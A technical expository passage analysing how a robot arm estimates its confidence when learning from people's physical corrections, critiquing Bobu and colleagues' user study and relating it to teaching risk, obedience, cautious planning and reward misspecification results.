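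The result supports the idea, but the two types of push overlap more than the p-value suggests. By the usual conversion, an F of 9.91 with 521 degrees of freedom means that the type of push accounts for about 2% of the variance in β̂. That probably understates the difference, since β̂ becomes very large when the wasted effort is close to zero, and a few such values can dominate the variance. Even so, the well-explained pushes varied so widely that some scored as low as the poorly explained ones. A low score therefore doesn't tell the robot whether a person was clumsy in correcting a feature it knows or competently corrected one it lacks.

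That is a reason to use probabilities instead of a cut-off. Bobu and colleagues introduce a variable E, which is 1 if the robot's features can explain the push and 0 if they can't (the 2018 paper calls it r, for relevance). They used the recordings, where E was known, to fit two curves for each feature, one for the β̂ values expected when E = 1 and one for those expected when E = 0. Both are chi-squared distributions, a family of lopsided curves for positive numbers. When a new push arrives, the robot finds the height of each curve at the push's β̂ and applies Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. In an invented example, the heights at a β̂ of 10 are 0.08 for E = 1 and 0.01 for E = 0, so the probability that the features explain the push is 0.08 ÷ 0.09, or 89%. At a β̂ of 1, the heights are 0.10 and 0.40, and the probability is 20%.

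Calibration also corrects for the choice of λ. Doubling λ halves every β̂ both in the recordings and in use, so the probabilities stay the same.

### From a full step to none

The last stage feeds this probability into the learning rule. If E = 1, the robot assumes that the person chose the new feature totals because they lower the cost, as before. If E = 0, it treats the change in the totals as random noise around the planned path, which carries no information about θ. Combining the two cases gives the estimated-β update:

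θ' = θ − α × w × (Φ_deformed − Φ_planned), with w = p₁L₁ ÷ (p₁L₁ + p₀L₀).

Here p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that the features can and can't explain the push. L₁ and L₀ measure how well each case predicts the change in the totals, ΔΦ. L₁ is exp(−θ'·ΔΦ), and L₀ is a bell curve centered on zero change. For a single feature, L₀ is √(ν/π) × exp(−νΔΦ²), where a larger ν makes the curve narrower. Because θ' appears on both sides of the equation, the robot has to solve it numerically.

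For most pushes, w is between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the robot is certain that its features explain the push, which gives the ordinary fixed-β update, and 0 if the robot is certain that they don't, which leaves the weights unchanged.

In the coffee scene, a sideways push lowered the height total by 0.4, and with α at 0.5 the fixed-β rule raised the height weight from 0 to 0.2. With ν set to 1 and an 89% probability that the features explain the push, the estimated-β rule raises the weight to 0.19, almost the full step. If that probability is 20%, it raises the weight to 0.07. After five pushes at 20%, the weight is 0.36, compared with 1.0 under the fixed-β rule. The robot still learns something false about height, but much more slowly.

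The protection the rule gives also depends on ν. If ν is close to zero or very large, L₀ becomes negligible, w goes to 1, and the robot learns from every push again. Bobu and colleagues recommend adjusting ν on recorded pushes until the weights respond to well-explained pushes and barely change for the rest. They had no automatic way to do this. Their online user study, in which the robot learned while people corrected it, used the curves fitted to these recordings.

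Calibrating on real people requires new recordings whenever a designer adds a feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) avoids this by fitting chi-squared curves to simulated paths, some of which pursue a given feature while others ignore it. The curves describe how much the feature varies across demonstrations, so they show which features a person neglected. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up to that line of work, replaces the single β with a separate value for each feature, since someone may watch the laptop closely and forget about the table. Both methods start from a list of candidate features, and the separate β values cover only those features.

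## Does avoiding the wrong lesson mean learning the right one?

The arm in the recordings followed a set path whatever people did to it, so those tests showed only that the confidence score tends to be lower when a feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues ran a user study to see whether the score helps a robot that learns while people push it. They published the study in 2018 and again, with the same results, in their 2020 paper.

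Twelve people took part, six women and six men aged 18 to 30. Ten had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before. Each person corrected the arm in four cup-carrying tasks, and the robot began each task with some of its weights wrong.

| Task | Fault to correct | Does the robot have the feature? | Extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup too high above the table | Yes | The robot should comply |
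| 2 | Cup too high above the table | No | Correct any other unwanted changes too |
| 3 | Cup held at the wrong angle | Yes | The robot should comply |
| 4 | Cup held at the wrong angle | No | Correct any other unwanted changes too |

Each participant did every task with both learning methods, in random order and without knowing how either worked. The fixed-β robot made the full update after every push, while the estimated-β robot scaled the update by the probability that its features could explain the push. At the start of a task, the researchers showed the participant the faulty path and then the path to teach. The participant practised once, did two recorded rounds and answered a questionnaire, then repeated this with the other method. The study recorded 192 runs in total.

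The researchers measured regret, the difference between the feature totals of the desired and actual paths. They also measured the total distance the weights travelled during learning. This total includes movement that the person later had to undo, so a weight that goes from 0 to 0.2 and back to 0 has travelled 0.4.

| Measurement | Feature missing | Feature known |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
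| Distance travelled by the weights | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

In the questionnaire, people reported less unintended learning with estimated β (p = 0.0046). The items asked, for example, whether they had to undo their own corrections and whether the robot spoiled parts of the task that were already right. Estimating β made no significant difference to whether they said the robot accomplished the task the way they wanted (p = 0.348) or understood how they wanted it done (p = 0.46).

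This pattern is expected from the update rule. In task 4, the estimated-β robot has no weight for the cup's angle. It can leave its other weights alone, but it can't learn to hold the cup upright, so it returns to the wrong angle after each push. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't let the robot "magically learn the correct behavior".

### How much can twelve people show?

Bobu and colleagues predicted that estimated β would be "not inferior" when the robot had the relevant feature, and they took the p-value of 0.9991 as support. That p-value means the two methods had almost the same average regret in this sample, but it doesn't show that they are equally good. To show that a new method is no worse than an old one, researchers normally decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, then check whether the data rule out a larger one, but Bobu and colleagues set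 no such limit.

A small sample can easily miss a real difference. In the simplest test, 12 people each try both robots and the researcher tests the average of the 12 differences. If the true average is half the standard deviation of those differences, the test will detect it only about one time in three. The true average has to be about 0.9 standard deviations for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

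The published analysis of regret has 187 degrees of freedom, close to the total of 192 runs. But those runs came from only 12 people, and runs by the same person tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than runs from 192 different people would. If the test treated the runs as nearly independent, its p-values are too small. The p-value for missing features (0.001) is low enough to leave some room for this error, and the result agrees with the questionnaire and with how the rule works. However, the study tested only two tasks, with one robot arm in one scene.

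For the questionnaire scale on unintended learning, Bobu and colleagues report F(1,7) = 9.15 and a p-value of 0.0046. That F statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.019, so either the degrees of freedom or the printed p-value must be wrong. Both p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but 0.019 would narrowly miss it after the simplest correction for testing three scales.

The paper also reports one result per scale without saying whether it covers all four tasks. This matters most for task completion, where the paper cites the lack of a difference as support for its prediction that people would find the methods equally good when the feature was known. If the result comes only from tasks where the feature was known, it doesn't show how people rated a robot that lacked the feature. If it covers all four, then people noticed less unintended learning without noticing that the robot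 did the job any better, which is plausible, but 12 people are too few to establish it.

The two extra instructions don't bias the comparison between methods, since both robots faced the same instruction in any given task. They do affect what the distance travelled by the weights means. In tasks 2 and 4, people had to correct whatever else went wrong, so when a fixed-β robot wrongly changed a known feature's weight, they pushed it again to change the weight back, and its weights moved away and then back. If a robot never learned anything, its weights would have travelled zero distance, which would have counted as a perfect result in these two tasks.

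### Did regret count the missing feature?

Regret could have the same weakness. Bobu and colleagues define it as |Φ(desired path) − Φ(actual path)|, where Φ is the list of feature totals. They don't say whether Φ included the feature the robot lacked in tasks 2 and 4. If it didn't, a robot could have carried the cup at the wrong angle and still had zero regret.

The coffee scene makes the difference easy to calculate. Suppose the person at the table wants the cup at a certain height and a certain distance from her body, and the true cost of a path is

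height error + 2 × body-distance error.

The robot has a feature for height but none for distance from the person's body. It starts with a height error of 0 and a body-distance error of 1, so the cost is 2. The person pushes the arm away from her body, and the arm dips.

| What the robot does | Height error | Body-distance error | True cost | Regret, height only | Regret, both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
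| Learns that she wants the cup lower | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Makes a fifth of that update | 0.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Ignores the push | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Learns to keep its distance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ignoring the push lowers the cost by 0.5, which is the most the method can do here. The remaining cost of 2 was there before she touched the arm, and only learning the missing feature can remove it. If regret counts only height, the robot that ignores her does exactly as well as the one that learns what she wanted, but if it counts both features, ignoring her still leaves a regret of 1.

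The user study's lower regret doesn't show that the estimated-β robot learned the intended behaviour. If regret was calculated without the missing feature, the result means that the robot kept its known features closer to where they should be. If the missing feature was included, the robot's whole path was closer to the desired one, though most of the improvement must still have come from the known features, because neither robot could learn the missing one.

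Even regret over both features understates the problem in this example, because it treats them as equally important while she cares twice as much about distance. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley (2018) instead defined regret by multiplying the feature differences by the person's true weights. With costs in place of rewards, their definition would give 2.5, 2.1, 2 and 0 for the four rows, the same as the true cost.

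The benefit of ignoring the person's pushes does grow if she keeps pushing. If each push adds 0.5 to the height error, the fixed-β robot's cost reaches 4 after four pushes, while the cost for the robot that ignores them stays at 2. Preventing unintended learning is therefore most valuable with a persistent teacher, but she is also the one who is most obviously not getting what she wants.

### Teaching risk

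*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) works out how badly a learner can do when it lacks some of the features its teacher cares about. A matrix A maps the full list of features to the ones the learner observes. In the simplest case, A keeps some features and drops the rest. The true reward is a weighted sum of all the features, with the weight vector w scaled to length 1.

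Some changes in behaviour are invisible to the learner because they leave every feature it observes unchanged. If v is such a change, then Av = 0. The teaching risk is

ρ = the largest value of w·v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

It measures how much true reward the learner can gain or lose through changes it can't see. A value of 0 means that nothing relevant is invisible, and a value of 1 means that everything relevant is. When A simply drops features, ρ is the square root of the missing features' share of the squared weights. In the coffee example, the weights 1 and 2 have a combined length of √(1² + 2²) = √5. The robot lacks the second feature, so

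ρ = 2 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.89.

Had it lacked height and known about distance from her body, ρ would have been 1 ÷ √5, or about 0.45.

Haug and colleagues show that if the learner matches the teacher perfectly on everything it observes, their true rewards differ by at most ρ times the distance between their full lists of feature totals. This bound applies to the robot that ignores the push. Its height is right and its distance from her is off by 1, so the difference in reward is at most 0.89 × 1. Multiplying by √5 to undo the scaling gives a maximum cost of 2, which is exactly the cost in the table. The bound can't be improved here because the robot's whole error is in the direction it can't observe.

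Their first theorem covers learners that match the teacher only approximately. If the observed totals differ by less than ε, then

difference in true reward < ε ÷ σ + ρ × D.

D is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two possible behaviours. σ is the smallest factor by which A scales a visible change, and it equals 1 when A only drops features. After the unintended learning, the robot's height is off by 0.5, so ε is just over 0.5. If both errors can range from 0 to 1, D is √2 and the bound is 0.5 + 0.89 × 1.41, or about 1.76. In the original units, the bound is a cost of about 3.9, well above the actual cost of 2.5.

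The two terms correspond to the two problems. Confidence estimation can keep the first term small by stopping bad updates to height. It has no effect on ρ, which depends only on which features the robot has and how much the person cares about each. The robot needs a new feature to reduce ρ.

Better demonstrations don't reduce it either, and an example from Haug and colleagues shows that they can make the worst case worse. Five cells stand in a row, with rewards rising from −1 on the left through 0 in the middle to 1 on the right. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy is to head right and then alternate between the last two cells. A learner that copies this perfectly, as far as it can tell, may instead head left and alternate between the two worst cells, since both policies put it in the middle cell equally often. In the worst case, the teacher does better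 by demonstrating a mediocre policy, such as going to the middle and alternating between that cell and its right-hand neighbour. The learner might then alternate between the middle cell and its left-hand neighbour, but that loses much less reward.

They also prove that if ρ is above zero, the truly best behaviour will look suboptimal under every objective the learner can express. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. In the coffee example, each error runs from 0 to 1, so the set has corners and the robot has a different problem. If it cares only about height, it gives a perfect score to the path she wants and to every other path at the right height, including those that pass right beside her.

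The bound describes the worst case, which may be much worse than the typical result. In simulations on 20-by-20 grids, Haug and colleagues gave learners random, incomplete views of 100 features. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, but learners often did well even when it was fairly high, and the researchers call the bound overly conservative in general. The robot also can't use the bound as a warning, because calculating ρ requires the person's true weights, including those on features missing from the robot's model. Haug and colleagues assume that the teacher knows these weights and what the learner can observe. A robot on its own has only indirect signs, such as low situational confidence.

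### What should the robot do when confidence is low?

Bobu and colleagues suggest a test for low confidence. For every objective it can represent, the robot finds the most probable β. If all of these values are below a threshold, it concludes that it doesn't understand the input. They propose different responses for different settings. A robot that shares a task with someone, such as carrying an object, could stop and ask. An assistive robot working close to a person could discard the input and continue. A robot with a suitable planner could act on whatever belief it has left.

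Discarding the input is the easiest response because it takes no extra time, requires no effort from the person, and doesn't change what the robot has learned about the features it knows. It is also the right response if the person brushed against the arm by accident, but if they pushed for a reason, the robot loses its only evidence that something was wrong.

That loss can be dangerous. Suppose a child reaches across the table, into the path of the hot coffee, and someone pushes the robot's arm away. The robot has no feature for distance from people, so its confidence is low. The arm yields, then heads back towards the planned path when the person lets go. The robot was right not to treat the push as a lesson about height, but continuing along the same path was a separate decision, and low confidence gave it no reason to think that path was safe.

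If continuing towards a real hazard is 50 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the robot should stop whenever the chance of a hazard is above about 2%. When a person gives a push that the robot can't explain, the chance could easily be that high. Bobu and colleagues propose discarding such inputs for robots that work close to a person's body, where a missing feature is especially likely to concern safety. A safer version would decide separately whether to learn from the push and how to move, so that the arm could slow down or wait while the weights stay unchanged.

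**Planning under the remaining uncertainty** may have the same result. In one version, the robot chooses the path with the lowest expected cost, averaged over its belief about the objectives. Bobu and colleagues point out that if β is zero for every objective, the input does not change that belief. The robot then plans as though nobody had touched it. In another version, the robot gives more weight to the objectives it is confident about, but it still chooses among objectives that all omit her body.

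Losey and O'Malley developed a more cautious planner for a robot that learns from corrections. The robot estimates each weight and its uncertainty with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. It then considers its best estimate and alternatives one standard deviation away, and looks for a path that performs well even under the worst of them.

Suppose this robot estimates that crossing a table is worth +0.1 to the person, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its three candidate values are −0.4, +0.1 and +0.6. It would cross if it acted on its best guess, but it plans for the worst case, in which crossing loses 0.4, so it goes round. Losey and O'Malley describe a similar case, in which someone pushes a robot away from a laptop and the robot becomes unsure about the table next to it. The cautious robot avoids the table altogether, even though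 the person may have wanted it to cross. Caution is a disadvantage when the robot avoids something harmless or useful.

In simulations, tracking uncertainty sped up learning and reduced regret, even though the simulated people gave biased corrections. The robot learned faster still when it could choose start positions and object layouts to draw out informative corrections. But the method assumes that the person and the robot share the same features, so the cautious planner takes no precaution about distance from the person's body.

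**Trying to decode a clumsy push** is a further option, since low confidence doesn't always mean that a feature is missing. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, designed a learning rule for people who push too hard or slightly the wrong way. An update helps only if it brings the estimated weights closer to the person's true weights. Written out, with e for the current error, g for the direction of the update and α for the step size, the condition is

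α²‖g‖² − 2α(e·g) < 0.

Before the robot interacts with anyone, a neural network learns a correction to the ordinary rule so that this condition holds for as many simulated pushes as possible. The designer supplies a guess about which preferences are likely and a model of how people make mistakes. In simulations and a user study, the new rule produced more accurate estimates and lower regret than existing methods for learning during a task.

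This recovers information that a robot would lose by discarding every odd push. But the true weights in the condition cover only features the robot has. If the designer expects people either to want a pitcher avoided or not to care about it, the rule steers a wide range of pushes towards one of those two answers. This helps when a push is clumsy, but it does harm when a feature is missing, because someone who pushes the arm for an unrelated reason may then teach the robot one of those answers with less effort than before.

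A robot can also obey orders without interpreting them. Milli and colleagues, who simulated a robot that could refuse orders, proposed that it should fall back on obedience when it seems to be missing features. The robot obeys the first few orders even if it would have chosen differently. For each order separately, it also finds the weights that best explain the order and checks whether it would have chosen the same action with those weights. A single order is easy to fit, so the actions should nearly always match if the robot has adequate features. If they often differ, the person is giving orders that no set of weights can justify, and the robot continues to obey.

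When features were missing, the robot with a trial period of ten orders earned more reward than one that always trusted its own inferences, and it did as well when none were missing. The test uses much the same clue as situational confidence, but the robot responds differently. An obedient robot gets the benefit of the missing feature without representing it, because the person took that feature into account when she gave the order.

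If the arm obeyed, it would stay where she pushed it. Her body-distance error would fall to 0 while she kept guiding the arm, and the cost would also fall to 0 if she kept the height right. But the robot would start beside her again on the next trip. Each order in the simulation named a whole action, whereas a push shows the robot where she wants the arm at one moment and doesn't specify the rest of the route.

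A robot that always obeys also carries out the person's mistakes. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with the right features can do at least as well as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. Their example is a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. They recommend that robots with imperfect models err on the side of obedience, but they didn't test this with physical pushes, where obeying an accidental bump could cause a collision.

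**Stopping to ask** is the only one of these responses that could bring the cost in the example down to 0 and keep it there, because the answer could identify what the robot lacks. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot explains in ordinary language which features it is uncertain about and requests demonstrations that address them. In a simulated tabletop task and a user study with a real arm, this recovered the person's objective significantly better than asking at random or passively collecting more demonstrations. But those questions concern features the robot already has. If someone answers "keep it away from me" and the robot has no feature for that, the person also needs a way to add one. They could, for instance, guide the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, a technique that Ngui and colleagues build on.

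Asking takes the person's time and attention and interrupts the task. How often the robot asks depends on its threshold for low confidence, which Bobu and colleagues suggest setting with a few simulated paths. If the threshold is high, the robot will question people whose pushes were just clumsy attempts to correct a feature it knows. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of questions, but the robot will then learn the wrong lesson from more of the pushes it should have questioned.

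## When is the robot's confidence wrong?

A low-confidence threshold is useful only if confidence falls when the robot lacks a feature and stays high when it has the right ones. Confidence did not follow this pattern in two of the four tasks for which Bobu and colleagues collected demonstrations. In one task, people taught a feature that the robot lacked, yet its confidence was high for some of those people. In the other, they taught a feature that the robot had, but its confidence was low.

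### Mistaking the person for the laptop

The false confidence appeared when people had to keep the cup away from their bodies. The same instruction had produced low confidence in another task, and the robot's features had not changed. The difference was the person's starting position.

All 12 paths kept the cup away from the person, and some also kept it far from the laptop. For one of these, the robot was highly confident in the objective that counts only the laptop, [0, 0, 1]. Other people took the shortest route that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop. For one of those paths, the robot's belief spread evenly over all 19 objectives at the lowest values of β.

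The laptop feature makes this mistake easy, because any path that stays outside the penalty sphere perfectly demonstrates avoiding the laptop, whatever the person intended. Bobu and colleagues call the two features correlated, since in this scene a path that is good for one is often good for the other.

When they combined all 12 demonstrations, the robot's confidence was low again, with the laptop objective slightly ahead of the rest. An invented example shows why combining the demonstrations worked and when it wouldn't. Suppose that a third of the robot's sample paths avoid the laptop, with a laptop cost of 0, and that the rest have a laptop cost of 1. At β = 0, the model therefore predicts that about four of 12 demonstrations will avoid the laptop by chance. The table gives the β at which the objective "avoid the laptop" best fits all 12 demonstrations.

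| Demonstrations that avoid the laptop | Best-fitting β | Probability of all 12, relative to β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 of 12 | 0.7 | 2 times |
| 8 of 12 | 1.4 | 16 times |
| 10 of 12 | 2.3 | about 600 times |
| 12 of 12 | the highest on the grid | up to 531,441 times |

The robot has almost no evidence that anyone cared about the laptop if half the paths don't avoid it, but if every path does, pooling the demonstrations makes the robot nearly certain of a mistaken guess. The robot in the study became uncertain again because people had taken different routes. If the person had been sitting where every route around her also went around the laptop, 12 demonstrations would have misled the robot more than one did.

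Bobu and colleagues call this a clear limitation, but they also find the robot's conclusions reasonable, because it either does the job using another feature or has low confidence. That defence holds while the laptop and the person stay where they are. If she moves her chair to the other side of the table, the robot will still steer round the laptop and may carry the coffee right past her. Because it was confident when it learned to avoid the laptop, it had no reason to ask her anything.

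### The angle between two features

Corrections can produce the same error, which is easiest to see in a simplified version of the confidence formula. That formula divides k by 2λ times the wasted effort. Suppose that a known feature changes only when the arm moves along one particular direction, and in proportion to how hard the person pushes that way. If a push u makes an angle a with this direction, only the part ‖u‖ cos a has any effect on the feature. The wasted effort is then ‖u‖² − ‖u‖² cos² a, which equals ‖u‖² sin² a, so

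β̂ = k ÷ (2λ‖u‖² sin² a).

Real features don't change in such straight lines, but the simplified formula shows the pattern. With k = 2 and λ = 1, it gives these values:

| Angle from the known feature | β̂ for a push of size 1 | β̂ for a push of size ½ | Effect on the known feature, compared with a direct push of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 33 | 133 | 98% |
| 30° | 4 | 16 | 87% |
| 60° | 1.3 | 5.3 | 50% |
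| 90° | 1 | 4 | 0% |

Suppose someone wants to change a missing feature and pushes in exactly the right direction for it. The angle a is then the angle between the best directions for the missing feature and the known one, so the score measures how similar the two features are at that point on the path. If the directions are 10 degrees apart, the push scores 33. A clumsy attempt to correct the known feature that is 30 degrees off scores only 4, although the robot should learn from that push and not the first.

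More worryingly, the last column shows that the method filters out false lessons best when they are small and lets the largest ones through. A push at 10 degrees changes the known feature almost as much as a direct push would, so the robot makes a large update with high confidence. A push at nearly 90 degrees gets a low confidence score, but it would have taught the robot little about that feature.

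Several known features add to the risk because the robot computes a separate β̂ for each. If pushes could vary in only two dimensions and three features had their best directions 60 degrees apart, every push would lie within 30 degrees of one of them. Every push of size 1 would then score at least 4 on at least one feature. With a seven-jointed arm, more pushes can miss every feature, but fewer can as the hypothesis space becomes more expressive.

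Strength also matters, since halving a push quadruples β̂. One light touch does little harm, but people often nudge a robot several times. At 60 degrees, a push of size 1 gives a β̂ of 1.3, while a push of size ¼ gives about 21. Four of the small pushes together change the known feature by about as much as the large one. The robot would discount most of the large push but learn almost fully from each small one, although they all point the same way.

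### When a good demonstration looks poor

The opposite error occurred when people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had a feature for distance from the table, and the best path by that measure drops to the tabletop immediately. Most people instead lowered the cup gradually, which is smoother and feels more natural.

In a simplified version, the cup starts 40 cm above the table and reaches it six steps later. If the cup is lowered all the way in the first step, its heights across the steps add up to 40 cm. If it descends gradually through 29, 19, 11, 6 and 2 cm, they add up to about 107 cm, which is far from the best result for "stay close to the table". But the gradual descent is almost exactly the best path for a mixture of closeness and efficiency. The robot can therefore interpret it as a poor demonstration of staying close to the table or as an excellent demonstration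 of the mixture.

Bobu and colleagues saw something like this in the demonstration they examined in detail. The robot's belief had weak peaks at several objectives that favoured the table, none clearly higher than the rest. After all 12 demonstrations, the robot settled on the correct weights, [0, 1, 0], with fairly high confidence. The researchers expect the problem to be more extreme with features that people find unintuitive, such as a system's total energy or a feature that a neural network has learned.

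They attribute the recovery to more data overcoming the noise in individual demonstrations. More data does average out mistakes that differ from person to person, but most of these people departed from the ideal path in the same way, so averaging does not remove their error. The table objective evidently still fitted the group better than the other 18 did. With a finer grid of weights, or with people who lowered the cup more slowly, the robot could have become confident in a mixture instead.

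It isn't clear that the robot was wrong to doubt a single demonstration. Perhaps people wanted the cup low and didn't think of moving it straight down. Or perhaps they also cared about smooth motion, which is sensible with a full cup of coffee but wasn't in the instruction. The recorded paths would look the same in both cases.

### A missing feature or a wrong model of the person?

The robot's confidence depends on two assumptions: that its features can express what the person wants, and that people act on their wishes roughly as the Boltzmann model predicts. If no objective explains the person's input well, either assumption could have failed, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell which.

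*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) similarly distinguishes behavioural misspecification, where the person doesn't act according to the assumed decision model, from statistical misspecification, where the learner's functions are too limited to represent what it has to estimate. Under behavioural misspecification, the learner can still compute a well-defined reward, but it may not be the one the person has.

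The two causes need different remedies. Suppose someone only wants the cup lower, but she also pushes the arm well to one side because of how she is sitting. The robot should learn to allow for her posture, since adding a feature for sideways distance would only teach it a preference she doesn't have. But if she wants the cup further from her body, allowing for her posture would remove the part of the push that expressed that preference.

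In theory, the problem extends beyond one ambiguous push. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair made up of a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. Several pairs can explain equally well a push that moves the cup away from the person's body and slightly down.

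| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| The cup further from her body | She pushes sensibly |
| The cup lower | She pushes much too far to the side |
| The cup closer to her body | She always does the opposite of what would help |
| Nothing in particular | She pushes this way whatever she wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Using an earlier theorem, they add that for any policy the observer adopts, some possible reward makes that policy's regret at least half of the worst regret possible.

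Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the last two rows of the table, absurd as they seem. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behaviour also yields a program for the behaviour itself. Adding a few lines to that program gives an empty explanation, such as "she wants nothing and does this anyway", so the empty explanation is never much longer than the simplest one available. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes equally little code, and it turns a competent person who wants the cup further away into a perverse one who wants it closer.

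They also argue that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to include the details of human bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for chocolate more than for wine. The claim about complexity is a conjecture with qualitative support, and the whole argument assumes a programming language that doesn't make the sensible account unusually short. But the result about reversed pairs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

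Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A robot that estimates β has one built in, which is that people tend to choose low-cost inputs. Since β is never negative, the robot rules out a person who consistently prefers high-cost inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that such a robot will fail, but the robot can't check its assumption from pushes alone, because it needs the assumption to interpret them.

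A more flexible model of people can also make the robot overconfident. If the robot could learn that a particular person pushes to the side by any amount, it could interpret her push away from her body as an accurate attempt to lower the cup. It would attribute the push to her supposed habit instead of a missing feature, and its confidence would stay high.

### How much error in the model is too much?

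No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so the practical question is how accurate it has to be. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) answers this for learners with unlimited data. If a robot assumes the Boltzmann model, the reward it learns has the same best behaviour as the true one as long as the person sometimes takes every possible action and takes the best one most often. The learned reward ranks all behaviours correctly only if the person follows the Boltzmann model exactly, though the robot can have the wrong value of β.

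In a method based on β, misjudging how noisy a person is changes only the scale of the learned reward, given enough data and a learner that is free to rescale it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how far the demonstrator then falls short of the best behaviour by the learner's standard. The bound grows with the square of the relative error, so it is 25 times as large when the noise is misjudged by 50% as when it is misjudged by 10%. But no value of β can represent a person's habit of pushing to one side.

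Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a small error in the model does not generally guarantee a small error in the reward. Suppose a low path has a reward of −1.00 and a high one has a reward of −1.01. With β at 1, the Boltzmann model predicts the low path 50.25% of the time. Swapping the rewards changes that to 49.75%. A departure of half a percentage point from the model is therefore enough to reverse the preference the learner infers.

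They prove similar results for other parts of the model. Many learners make assumptions about how much less a person values later rewards (the discount rate) and about how actions change the world. An error in either assumption, however small, can leave the learned reward far from the true one. On their scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all behaviours identically, they can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. At that distance, the two rewards, standardised and treated as vectors, point 60 degrees apart.

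These are worst cases, and not all of them apply to a robot arm. The result about small departures from the model requires a set containing every reward of some fixed size, far more rewards than three features can express. Skalse and Abate also note that restricting the set might avoid some of the other failures, if it still contains the true reward. In the two-path example, the person acts almost at random, so a robot that estimates β would have little confidence and learn little.

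The learner in these proofs finds a false reward that reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. This matters for confidence estimation because low confidence is a sign of bad fit, so a robot in that position would get no warning. A wrong model of the person can therefore cause false doubt, as in the table task, or false confidence.

Better models of people do help in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of the person from data in 2019 but ran into significant practical problems.

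People also change as they teach. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work on imperfect demonstrators assumes their way of acting stays fixed. Someone who has never pushed a seven-jointed arm will probably do it badly at first and improve, so the robot's low confidence in the first few minutes may reflect inexperience. Bobu and colleagues reduced this problem by letting people practise before recording them, but few owners of a household robot would practise first.

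### What the calibration data leave out

The two curves that turn β̂ into a probability for corrections come from labelled pushes. Bobu and colleagues could label the pushes because they had told each person what to correct. Outside a laboratory, the robot doesn't receive these labels.

The curve for unexplained pushes also depends on which missing features the researchers thought to include, and their recordings covered corrections to only three features. In the simplified formula, if all the missing features in the recordings lie between 60 and 90 degrees from a known one, full-strength pushes score between 1 and 1.3. A missing feature they left out might lie at 20 degrees, where a full-strength push scores 8.5. The robot would classify that push as well explained, because no push for a missing feature scored that high in its calibration data.

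Differences in people's strength cause a similar problem, because calibration cancels out the designer's choice of λ but not how hard a person pushes. If a new user pushes half as hard as the people in the recordings, her scores will be four times as high, and the robot will be too confident in her corrections. Dividing the wasted effort by the total effort would make the score depend only on the angle of the push. This might reduce the bias, but it would be a different estimator and need its own tests.

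The robot also starts by assuming a 50% chance that its features can explain a push. In the earlier invented example, a β̂ of 10 raised that probability to 89%. If only one push in ten concerned a feature the robot has, the same β̂ would give 47%. If nine in ten did, a β̂ of 1 would give 69% instead of 20%. The right starting probability depends on the home and the task, and it can't be estimated from recordings in which the experimenters choose what people correct.

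The robot's confidence can also be wrong because the solver that looks for the smallest equivalent push may return a bad answer if it starts from a bad guess. If the answer is too large, the person's push looks more efficient than it was, which raises β̂. Bobu and colleagues got reasonable results by starting the search from a push of zero.

### Which errors can more varied input correct?

More input of the same kind corrects only mistakes that differ from one input to the next.

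The scene also has to vary to break a correlation between features. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same features but different layouts. Teaching in the first yields a reward that works in both. Teaching only in the second leaves a wider range of possible rewards, some of which fail in the first, and even unlimited ideal feedback doesn't narrow that range. A robot may therefore learn less from ten more demonstrations at the same table than from one demonstration after someone has moved the laptop.

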